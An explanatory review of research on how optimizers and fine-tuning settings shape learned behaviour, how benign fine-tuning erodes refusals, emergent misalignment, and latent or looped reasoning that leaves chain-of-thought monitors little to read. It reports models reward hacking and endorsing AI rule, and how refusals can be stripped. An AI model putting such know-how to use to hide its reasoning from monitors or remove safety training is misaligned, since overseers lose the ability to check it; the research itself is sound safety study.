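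GD thus learns simple solutions before complicated ones, adding one pattern at a time. Dragutinović and Ranganath call this a simplicity bias and show that Spectral GD lacks it. Whether losing this bias is harmful depends on what the weak patterns are. A weak pattern could be an accidental clue that a network should ignore, or a rare disease that a diagnostic model has to recognise.

In this simple network, both methods eventually reach the same correct answer, so the theory describes only how they get there. The path they take matters when training stops early or when several solutions fit the data. The proof also assumes that the weights start close to zero and that the network's patterns already line up with those in the data.

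*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) reports a similar analysis of deeper linear networks, and also tracks patterns that come only from the initial weights and have no basis in the data. Such a pattern fades ever more slowly under GD, but disappears completely in a finite time under an idealised Muon. Muon therefore speeds up the removal of unsupported patterns as well as the learning of weak ones, so it would be wrong to describe it simply as having less preference for simple solutions.

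Their analysis also suggests that much of the change comes from switching from GD to Adam. Under GD, the time a pattern takes to emerge grows without limit as its initial strength approaches zero. Under SignGD, as under Muon, that time stays bounded. In Adam itself, the constant ε brings back some of the delay where gradients are very small. Engineers add ε for numerical stability, but its value can affect which patterns a network learns early.

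### Memorising the examples instead of the rule

Dragutinović and Ranganath then tested a task with several solutions. A network had seven input domains and seven output domains, which could stand for seven hospitals with different scanners. Each input domain had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn a given number into the same output vector in every domain. All the inputs passed through a shared hidden layer large enough to memorise each combination of domains separately.

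During training, the network saw each input domain paired with only two output domains, so it saw 14 of the 49 possible pairs. SGD and Spectral GD both fitted the training examples perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also gave the right answers on the other 35 pairs. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, meaning it used about four independent patterns, as many as the task requires. The layer trained with Spectral GD used many more.

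The proposed explanation is that a solution shared by all the domains receives gradient from every training pair, so under SGD it grows faster than a solution that serves only one pair. Spectral GD removes this advantage by making the steps equal, so other conditions, such as the random initial weights, determine which solution the network learns.

The routing task is a clear case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, except that it came from a deliberate engineering choice instead of a random seed. But the network was tiny and linear, and the experiment used Spectral GD, not the full Muon that developers run.

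### A misleading pixel

In another experiment, Dragutinović and Ranganath trained a small image classifier with full Muon. They added a bright pixel to every MNIST training image in a way that revealed the digit. The classifier could learn to read the digit, look for the pixel, or do both. They measured its accuracy on images without the pixel.

With all three optimizers, the classifier eventually came to rely on the pixel, and its accuracy on clean images fell. With SGD, it kept relying on the digits alone for much longer, and its best accuracy on clean images was higher than with Adam or Muon. A developer who stopped training when that accuracy peaked would therefore have got a better model from SGD.

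This result held at a pixel intensity of 1, but the order reversed when the researchers raised the intensity to about 3.5. The pixel was then the stronger pattern, so SGD learned it first and did worse than both other optimizers, while Muon's accuracy hardly dropped. Dragutinović and Ranganath contrast this with an earlier study by Vasudeva and colleagues, in which the misleading clue was the colour of the digit and 99 percent of the training images contained it. Colour was easier to learn than shape, and Muon learned the task fastest. Muon thus seems to help when the misleading clue is stronger than the real one and to hurt when it is weaker, and developers rarely know which is true of real training data.

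The pixel experiment is weaker evidence about language model developers' switch from Adam to Muon, because Adam also did worse than SGD on the clean images. The case against Muon therefore rests mostly on a comparison with SGD, which these developers were not using. SGD is not a realistic alternative for them either. Ruan and colleagues left it out of their language experiments because it does not train such models effectively.

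### Evidence that Muon learns better features

Comparisons with Adam mostly favour Muon. Wang and colleagues trained the 160-million-weight language model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, a few of whom appeared very often and most only rarely, as in real text. They then tested it on each person's birthday, employer and other details. The model did equally well with either optimizer on the people who appeared often, but with Muon it was substantially more accurate on the rare ones and varied less between runs. Muon's advantage shrank when the researchers made the frequencies more even, which fits the explanation that Muon gives rare facts as large a step as common ones.

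They also found that most of the benefit comes from using Muon for the parts of the network thought to store facts. With Muon for only those parts and Adam for the rest, the validation loss was 3.59, almost as low as with Muon throughout. With Muon for only the weights that decide which words attend to which, the loss was 3.89, hardly better than with Adam throughout. On a task that depends mainly on those attention weights, Muon and Adam did about equally well on rare cases.

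Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for data in which some classes are much more common than others. They proved that, in simple models, Spectral GD learns all the main components of the data at equal rates. In experiments on various unbalanced datasets, Muon and Shampoo generalised better than their conventional counterparts and Adam. Dragutinović and Ranganath criticise the same mechanism, but these experiments tested it on data where the weak patterns are worth learning.

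To study robustness, Ruan and colleagues trained two image classifiers and two language models with 124 and 354 million weights, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer. They tested the classifiers on noisy, blurred and otherwise damaged photographs, and the language models on text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD was slightly better for one classifier on blurred images and digital distortions. Networks pre-trained with Muon also did at least as well as the others when adapted to new tasks. Two of the four authors also worked on the study of rare facts, so the two papers are not fully independent.

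They link this robustness to the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers. In the last layer of one image classifier, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* shows mathematically that, for a particular class of networks, Adam and Muon both tend to increase a margin during training, but each increases a different kind of margin.

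A model could be robust to typing errors but still rely on a misleading clue, or the reverse. Typing errors make every clue harder to read, whereas the MNIST pixel was perfectly readable until it was no longer there.

The two sides also interpret effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions a matrix uses, in opposite ways. In the smaller language model, the effective rank of the internal activations averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam, which Ruan and colleagues take as a sign of richer features. Dragutinović and Ranganath take the high effective rank of the hidden layer in their routing network as a sign of memorisation. Both may be right about their own task. The routing problem has a simple rule that needs only four directions, whereas ordinary text contains an enormous number of patterns worth representing. An engineer therefore cannot tell from effective rank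 alone whether a change of optimizer was an improvement.

### When Muon has no advantage

Even Muon's speed depends on the problem. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW, GD and SignGD on reconstructing a matrix as a product of smaller ones, trying 20 or 25 learning rates for each optimizer. On plain low-rank problems, AdamW reached a far lower error than Muon, for example about 2 × 10⁻¹³ compared with 2 × 10⁻⁸, although both are tiny. When only some of the matrix's entries were available, the two did about equally well. When the factors could not contain negative numbers, Muon's error was usually much lower, in one case 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ compared with 6 × 10⁻³ for AdamW.

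The learning rate mattered more than the choice of optimizer. On the plain and partly observed problems, changing only the learning rate typically changed the final error by about 11 orders of magnitude across the rates tested. In nearly all of 19 settings, the optimizers ranked differently when they shared a default learning rate than when each used its best one. An AI agent that tries a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate could easily pick the wrong optimizer, even by its own search metric.

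*TAPIOCA* (2026) reports that a 12-layer network that learned to evaluate polynomials also had a lower error with Adam than with Muon, both on problems like those in its training data and on problems from a different range. Together, the studies show that the optimizer can affect what a network learns, but they don't support a general claim that Muon makes networks worse.

### Adam's effect on a model's internal coordinates

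The choice of optimizer can also affect how easy a model is to interpret. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes information between its layers in a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In theory, no position in this list should be special, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the outputs exactly the same. In practice, a few positions contain values many times larger than the others. Researchers say that such a model has a privileged basis, meaning that individual positions carry special significance.

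Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). They studied a model with 200 million weights and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, 20 to 60 of which had extreme values in a typical layer. They measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. They expected a kurtosis of about 3 if the model had no preferred coordinates, but it was far higher.

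They first suspected layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers between layers. They replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. They next considered rounding errors, which depend on the coordinates a computer uses to store numbers. To test this, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read from it. The model performed as well as before and the kurtosis of its residual stream fell to almost exactly 3, but extreme values still appeared in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations. They provisionally blamed Adam, the strongest remaining candidate, because it scales the step for each weight separately.

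The example of the two capitals shows how Adam could have this effect. Rotating the coordinates changed SignGD's step but not the direction in which GD or Muon moved. Adam's updates therefore depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its weights, so the network can come to favor some of them.

Caples and Neuhaus later tested this directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same small language model, with 12 million weights, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose to more than 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout with SGD. They used such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam caused the effect in this model, but it cannot show that Adam is the only cause in large ones.

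Muon has no built-in preference for particular coordinates, so one might expect it to remove the extreme values, which also make a model harder to compress. The findings so far are mixed:

- *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-weight model whose developers combined Muon with two architecture changes to prevent extreme values. It withstood compression much better than a model trained with Adam, but the comparison does not separate Muon's share from that of the other changes.
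- *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, but describes the differences as small.
- *S2D* (2026) found large extreme values with both AdamW and Muon.
- *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) greatly reduced them by changing the architecture while still training with Adam.

Adam may therefore better explain why extreme values line up with single coordinates than why they occur at all. This matters to anyone who examines a model one coordinate at a time. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders, a common tool for interpreting models, line up with the extreme coordinates. If that is right, researchers may need to check an interpretability method that works on a model trained with Adam before relying on it for a model trained with another optimizer.

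### Whether the optimizer affects alignment

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether pre-training a large language model with Muon instead of Adam changes how often it refuses harmful requests, deceives users or pursues unintended goals. The existing evidence concerns small networks, factual knowledge, robustness and internal structure. It makes an effect on alignment plausible but is not enough to predict the effect's size or direction.

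The closest work is on fine-tuning, where a model gets much of its behaviour as an assistant. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) found that switching to Muon after pre-training with Adam disrupted some of what the model had learned, and that larger updates did more damage. The damage was smaller with LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to small additions to the weights. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) similarly found that models forget less when pre-training and fine-tuning use the same optimizer.

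A more recent paper, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), found little evidence of a meaningful penalty for switching optimizers between training stages, in tests that included open models with up to 14 billion weights. Keeping the same optimizer sometimes reduced forgetting but did not improve final performance. Forgetting depended more on how far a model's outputs had moved from the original model's than on which optimizer was used.

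These three studies measured knowledge and task performance, so they don't show that safety training survives a change of optimizer. A model can keep its knowledge and skills while losing its tendency to refuse. Researchers have measured how a more ordinary training setting, the learning rate, affects that loss.

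## Learning rate, batch size and the loss of safety training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve its answers to a company's customers. Companies and researchers often start from an open model, such as Meta's Llama, that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. They choose the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data, and an AI agent could easily make these choices for them.

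Suppose the new examples are all harmless questions with helpful answers. Fine-tuning then looks for weights θ that make those answers as likely as possible, by minimising

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its answer. The sum contains no harmful requests, so the loss can fall while the model stops refusing them. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral, another open model, answered more harmful prompts after fine-tuning on ordinary maths, text classification or code.

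In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient that would strengthen a model's refusals with the gradients that would improve its maths or code, and found that they mostly pointed in conflicting directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest components of each gradient made up 85 percent of the safety gradient, 45 percent of the maths gradient and 35 percent of the code gradient. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a few directions in weight space, which the much broader updates for maths and code can easily disturb.

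### What Kim and colleagues changed

The usual measure of this damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. For K prompts h₁ to h_K,

ASR = (1/K) Σ S(f(hᵢ))

where f(hᵢ) is the model's response and S is 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, asked how much of the damage comes from the training settings. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat (7 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B (1 billion) on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers. They measured utility with MT-Bench, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o grades a model's answers from 1 to 10, and ASR with 520 harmful prompts.

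The researchers varied three settings and kept the data and the loss function the same. For the larger model, they tried learning rates of 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256. They also tried gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before changing the weights, with 1, 5, 10 and 20 batches. Since a model learns more slowly with cautious settings, they trained those runs for more epochs.

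With the default settings, the larger model had an ASR of 15.96 percent, or 83 of the 520 prompts. With the best settings Kim and colleagues found, its ASR was 4.62 percent, or 24 prompts, and its utility rose from 4.46 to 4.89. Elsewhere they report a utility of 3.88 for what appears to be the same default model, but the tuned model scored higher than either figure. Tuning also cut the ASR of two other small models, a Qwen model from 63 to 13 percent and a Phi model from 49 to 18 percent.

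The scoring was crude because a response counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry", "illegal" or even "Hello!". A model could therefore give full instructions for a crime and still pass by mentioning that it is illegal. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the responses for harm from 1 (safe) to 5, and the average fell from 1.59 to 1.34, so the improvement does not depend only on the word list.

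The tuned model's score on a set of complex but harmless prompts fell from 80.5 to 74.8, a drop that did not show up on MT-Bench. Better settings prevented much of the safety loss measured with plain harmful requests, but they did not make the model safe. On jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, the tuned model's ASR was still 49 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the default model.

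### The safety basin

Kim and colleagues explain these results with the idea of a "safety basin", from earlier work by Peng and colleagues. The basin is a region around the original weights in which a model keeps refusing harmful requests. The model stays useful across a wider region, so training can move it out of the basin while it remains useful.

A high learning rate moves the weights further with each update. A small batch makes the gradient noisier and requires more updates per pass over the data. One pass over Dolly takes about 900 updates at a batch size of 16 and 56 at 256. A high learning rate and a small batch both make the weights more likely to leave the basin.

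Kim and colleagues tested the idea by adding random noise to the weights without any training. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's refusals had disappeared, while its utility was declining only slowly. Across fine-tuned models, they found that the attack success rate tended to be higher the further the weights were from the original.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a model's weights throughout training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They trained a copy of a model on harmful examples to find a "danger direction" in the space of weights. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights drifted in that direction. As the drift grew from 0 to 6, an automatic safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. This pattern is consistent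 with a basin with an edge, and it means a safety check early in a run can give a good result shortly before the model stops refusing harmful requests.

If distance is the problem, a developer can try to hold the weights back. Kim and colleagues did this by keeping a running average of the weights w during training:

w̄ₜ = m w̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − m) wₜ

With m = 0.25, the ASR on Dolly fell to 2.7 percent at a utility of 4.33, slightly below the default model's. With m = 0.4, the ASR fell to zero, but utility dropped to 3.29. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower ASR to the method retaining what the original model knew. Their formula, as printed, makes this doubtful, because at m = 0.25 the original weights make up less than 0.1 percent of the average after five updates. The benefit may instead come from smoothing out the most recent steps. Another of their tests supports their explanation better.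 They mixed some of the original weights back into a fine-tuned model, which also lowered the ASR, while utility stayed fairly steady.

### The data mattered too

Kim and colleagues also compared datasets. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions and answers, gave an ASR of 18.46 percent. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a collection that includes more step-by-step reasoning, gave zero. With 50,000 ORCA examples, the ASR was 0.19 percent, or one prompt in 520. The utility scores for the two ORCA runs were 4.83 and 5.04, about as good as with Alpaca.

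Changing the dataset therefore reduced the ASR at least as much as tuning the settings did, which supports the view that data largely determines how a model behaves. However, screening for harmful content would not have distinguished the datasets, because all three were harmless. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembled a set of safety examples more closely than the others did, but its similarity score was only 0.013 on a scale that goes up to 1, which they considered too low to explain the result. A developer who carefully vets the data may therefore approve a dataset that weakens refusals, and the settings then determine how much it weakens them.

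### What a search would have chosen

Kim and colleagues' results for three datasets show what an automated search would choose if its only metric were utility. The third dataset, Absolutely Obedient Agent (AOA), is an attack that uses only ten examples, none with harmful content, to train a model to obey every instruction.

| Training data | Default settings | Tuned settings | Best by utility alone |
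|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Utility 4.46, ASR 15.96% | Utility 4.89, ASR 4.62% | Tuned |
| AOA | Utility 3.03, ASR 45.77% | Utility 3.03, ASR 0% | Tie |
| Alpaca | Utility 4.98, ASR 18.46% | Utility 4.67, ASR 8.08% | Default |

On Dolly, the search would pick the safer model by luck. On AOA, it would have no basis for choosing between a model that answers nearly half of the harmful prompts and one that answers none. On Alpaca, it would pick the less safe model because its utility is 0.31 points higher.

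Now let the search maximise U − λA, where U is utility, A is the ASR in percentage points, and λ is the amount of utility worth giving up to lower the ASR by one point. On AOA, any positive λ breaks the tie in favour of the safe settings. On Alpaca, the tuned settings win if

4.67 − 8.08λ > 4.98 − 18.46λ

which holds when λ is greater than about 0.03. With λ = 0.05, the scores are 4.27 for the tuned settings and 4.06 for the default. With λ = 0.02, the default still wins, by 4.61 to 4.51. Adding safety to the metric is therefore not enough if its weight is too small, and choosing the weight is a judgement about values that somebody has to make before the search starts.

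Training methods often combine the two goals in the same way, by adding a safety loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the loss on the new task (*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2025). Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that the best weight differed so much between tasks that one suited to writing code could make a model much less safe, or too cautious, in mathematics. An agent that reuses a weight from an earlier project could easily choose a bad one.

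A search on utility and ASR can also favor a model that refuses too much, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR. MT-Bench would reveal that extreme case but could miss a milder one, as it missed the drop of almost six points on harmless prompts in Kim and colleagues' tuned model. The search in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) guards against this by scoring each trained model on both its unsafe answers and how often it refused harmless requests. It covered all 108 combinations of six learning rates, three numbers of epochs and six batch sizes.

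### Longer training and stronger defences

Kim and colleagues conclude that developers can largely avoid the loss of safety by choosing better settings. Newer studies confirm that settings matter but give less reason to think that good settings are enough to prevent the loss.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for up to 20 epochs on maths problems or on database code. They also tried four published defences, all of which mix safety examples into the training. The table gives the ASR without a defence and with DeepAlign, the most effective of the four.

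| Training data | Defence | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | None | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Maths | DeepAlign | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Code | None | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Code | DeepAlign | 1.5% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

The defences slowed the loss of safety but did not stop it. Task accuracy generally kept rising with more epochs, so a search for the highest accuracy would have tended to select the longer, less safe runs. The other settings were reasonable. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, both within the range that Kim and colleagues tried.

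They propose changing the update itself. At each step, their program compares the task gradient with a safety gradient computed from a single refused request. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task gradient before changing the weights. After five epochs, Llama's ASR was zero on both tasks, and its maths accuracy was 84.7 percent, compared with 84.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) likewise argue in *Learning to Stay Safe* that the trade-off between safety and utility comes from training methods that don't adapt to risk and is not fundamental. Both groups were testing their own methods, but their results suggest that engineering can protect refusals as well as damage them.

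The damage can also happen quickly. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples for five epochs, which is only 25 updates at their batch size of 20. The ASR rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, at which Kim and colleagues had also found a persistently high ASR. This run was easy to recognise as a failure because the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent.

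Guo and colleagues' results with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, are more worrying for anyone who relies on ordinary benchmarks. The ASR rose from 2.4 percent after 100 examples to 44.8 percent after 5,000, but MMLU was still 65.3 percent and the score on a reading test had improved from 83.7 to 86.2. The effect was much smaller in a Qwen model trained the same way, whose ASR rose from 7.3 to 9.1 percent. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size from the full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of LoRA.

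### How easily refusals come back

A developer who notices the damage can often repair it with little extra training. Guo and colleagues brought the ASR back to zero with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered the ASR considerably, without any training. They found that the fine-tuned model still had a signal to refuse in its middle layers, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it near the output. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing.

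They argue that a fine-tuned model can still recognize harm, but that fine-tuning has disconnected this recognition from refusal. They doubt that conflicting gradients are the main cause, because even the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety raised the attack success rate to more than 52 percent. Choosing those examples did reduce the damage in most cases, so gradient conflict may still account for some of it.

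This ease of repair supports the argument that engineering mistakes are reversible, provided that somebody tests for refusals after the last change to the weights. It also limits how far the results apply to leading developers, because a developer that controls the whole process can add safety examples at the end or repeat the safety training. The studies used open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and much larger models may respond differently. The experiments examined only fine-tuning after safety training had ended, so they do not cover the learning rate used in pre-training or reinforcement learning.

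### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers harmless questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings, including that such a model can endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets.

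Researchers measure it by asking open questions and having a language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense.

Inductive bias offers a partial explanation. A thousand examples of bad financial advice fit both a model that gives bad advice only about money and a model that is harmful in general. Askin and colleagues cite evidence that training reaches the general solution more easily, so different settings might steer a model towards the narrow one.

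In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to push the model towards a different solution. The researchers looked for a run that had learned the financial examples at least as well as another but behaved better on unrelated questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they collected more answers. In most of their experiments with other models and datasets, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. The settings therefore seemed to affect misalignment mainly by changing how thoroughly the model learned the bad examples, although the schedule experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

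The size of the LoRA adapter mattered little in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. They did this once with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, and once with adapters of rank 32 throughout the network, at half the learning rate. In both cases the model became misaligned in the first phase, recovered after only 40 examples of good advice, and seemed to resist the second round of bad advice. But the good answers in the data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again, so a superficial difference in length had produced what looked like lasting protection.

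A defence can also fail when training runs for more steps. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that restrains the internal features linked to emergent misalignment. The method worked for one epoch, but the misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

An ASR test may not detect this. Rao and colleagues also gave their models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment, because the change appeared mainly in answers to harmless questions. A search that added only ASR to its metric could therefore still select a model with emergent misalignment.

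## Architecture changes that make a model easier or harder to read

Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers use another program, usually a language model, to read this chain of thought (CoT) and flag signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) reports that models that exploit flaws in their reward or manipulate data often admit it in their CoT, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Developers can read this reasoning partly because of the transformer's architecture. A different architecture could prevent that even if the training data and the reward stayed the same.

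### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. During the pass, information moves up from layer to layer, and later positions in the text can use what the layers computed for earlier ones. Information from the last layer can get back to the first only when the model turns its result into a token and takes that token as its next input.

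Suppose a model has 8 layers and a problem takes 1,320 steps, each needing the result of the one before. If each layer can do one step, the model needs at least 165 passes, with a written token between passes. A longer prompt would not help, because the model processes its positions in parallel.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes. The architecture guarantees only that the model must write something on these tasks. Whether people can understand the text depends on the model's training on human language, and a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Monitoring is less dependable on easier tasks, where a model may write out its reasoning from habit without needing to.

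### Feeding vectors back instead of words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the need to write. At the end of each pass, a language model holds a list of numbers h, its last hidden state. An ordinary model converts h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

p = softmax(Wh)

and then picks one token and feeds it into the next pass. The method of Hao and colleagues, called Coconut, skips this conversion and feeds h itself into the next pass. Researchers call this latent reasoning. The vector can carry information that the choice of a single token would throw away, and the model writes nothing while it works.

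Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, in stages. They first trained it on examples with fully written reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, then the second step too, and so on until only the answer was still written out. The loss covered only the remaining text, so training did not push the vectors to resemble the sentences they had replaced.

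The researchers tested the model on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The table gives the accuracy and the average number of tokens, counting each vector as one token. "Staged training only" means they removed the written steps in the same way but put no vectors in their place.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9%, 25.0 tokens | 98.8%, 92.5 tokens | 77.5%, 49.4 tokens |
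| Answer only | 16.5%, 2.2 tokens | 93.8%, 3.0 tokens | 76.7%, 8.2 tokens |
| Staged training only | 21.6%, 2.3 tokens | 99.9%, 3.0 tokens | 95.5%, 8.2 tokens |
| Coconut | 34.1%, 8.2 tokens | 99.8%, 9.0 tokens | 97.0%, 14.2 tokens |

Coconut used far fewer tokens than written reasoning on all three tasks. It was much more accurate on ProsQA but clearly less accurate on the maths problems. The vectors contributed little to the gains on logic, since staged training without them did almost as well. They mattered more in maths, where they raised accuracy from 21.6 to 34.1 percent. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained with vectors from the start, the model did no better than one that answered directly. Coconut therefore still needed written reasoning to learn from, although it no longer produced any.

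A monitor would have very little left to read, because six of the 8.2 tokens on GSM8k were vectors and the other two or so were the answer.

Hao and colleagues tried to recover the rest in two ways. They applied the usual conversion, softmax(Wh), to a vector and looked at the most probable tokens. In a maths problem, the first vector often corresponded to intermediate results of the calculation. They also interrupted the model after one or two vectors and made it continue in words. In one logic puzzle with invented categories, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33, after the first vector. After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which belongs to a different branch of the puzzle. The first vector had apparently represented several options, so a monitor that translated it into its most likely word would have reported a path the model did not take. The researchers could also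 check their readings against the known structure of the puzzle, which they could not do for an agent's plans on an open-ended task.

Some later methods keep the vectors closer to language. SoftThinking, as *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes it, feeds back a probability-weighted mixture of the vocabulary's token vectors, so an overseer could at least list the words in the mixture. CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text, which encourages the hidden steps to follow the same order as written ones. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies how the hidden steps of CODI and Coconut influence one another in models with up to 4 billion weights. This research is still far from producing a tool that reliably translates a large model's hidden reasoning into text.

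### Running the same layers many times

Another way to reduce the need for text is to do more work before each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with 3.5 billion weights and only 8 layers. Two layers take in the text, the next four run in a loop, and the last two produce the token. With r loops, the effective depth is

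2 + 4r + 2

which is 132 layers for 32 loops. The problem with 1,320 steps would then need 10 passes instead of 165, so far less of the work would have to go through text. The text is also a narrow channel. This model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so one token carries at most 16 bits, while its hidden state has 5,280 numbers at each position.

On GSM8k, the finished model solved 42.1 percent of the problems with 32 loops and none with one loop, under the more lenient of two scoring rules. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that went through the middle layers only once. After each had trained on 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10.2 percent and the twin 2.2 percent. But the twin used much less computation per token, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of looping from the benefit of extra computation. Training the looped model took nearly as much computation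 as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion weights would have. The looped model still wrote out its steps in this test, because looping supplements written reasoning and doesn't prevent it.

Two ordinary engineering settings, normalisation and learning rate, determined whether the model used its loops, and therefore how much of its work was hidden. In the first attempt, training stalled because the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. The second attempt recovered from a similar start, but the model learned not to use the result of the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt worked after the team changed the normalisation and lowered the peak learning rate.

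*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the effective depth D:

accuracy = α log(D) + β

Doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers therefore adds as much as doubling it from 24 to 48. On simple reasoning tasks, adding depth by looping helped about 1.19 times as much as adding layers with their own weights. Looping also doesn't lengthen the text, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out, whereas written reasoning and Coconut's vectors both take up more of the context as the reasoning grows.

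Researchers have since used the approach in more practical models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained the Ouro models on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. With four loops, the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Looping made the models better at combining facts but didn't let them store more (about 2 bits per weight with or without it).

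Overseers can get some information from a looped model. Ouro can produce a provisional next token after every loop, so a reader can see how its prediction changes. The model of Geiping and colleagues can stop looping when its prediction settles, and it took about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on school maths. Some of its hidden states also moved in circles during numerical work. These measurements show where a model uses more computation and sometimes what pattern the computation follows, but they don't provide text that a monitor could check for an intention to cheat.

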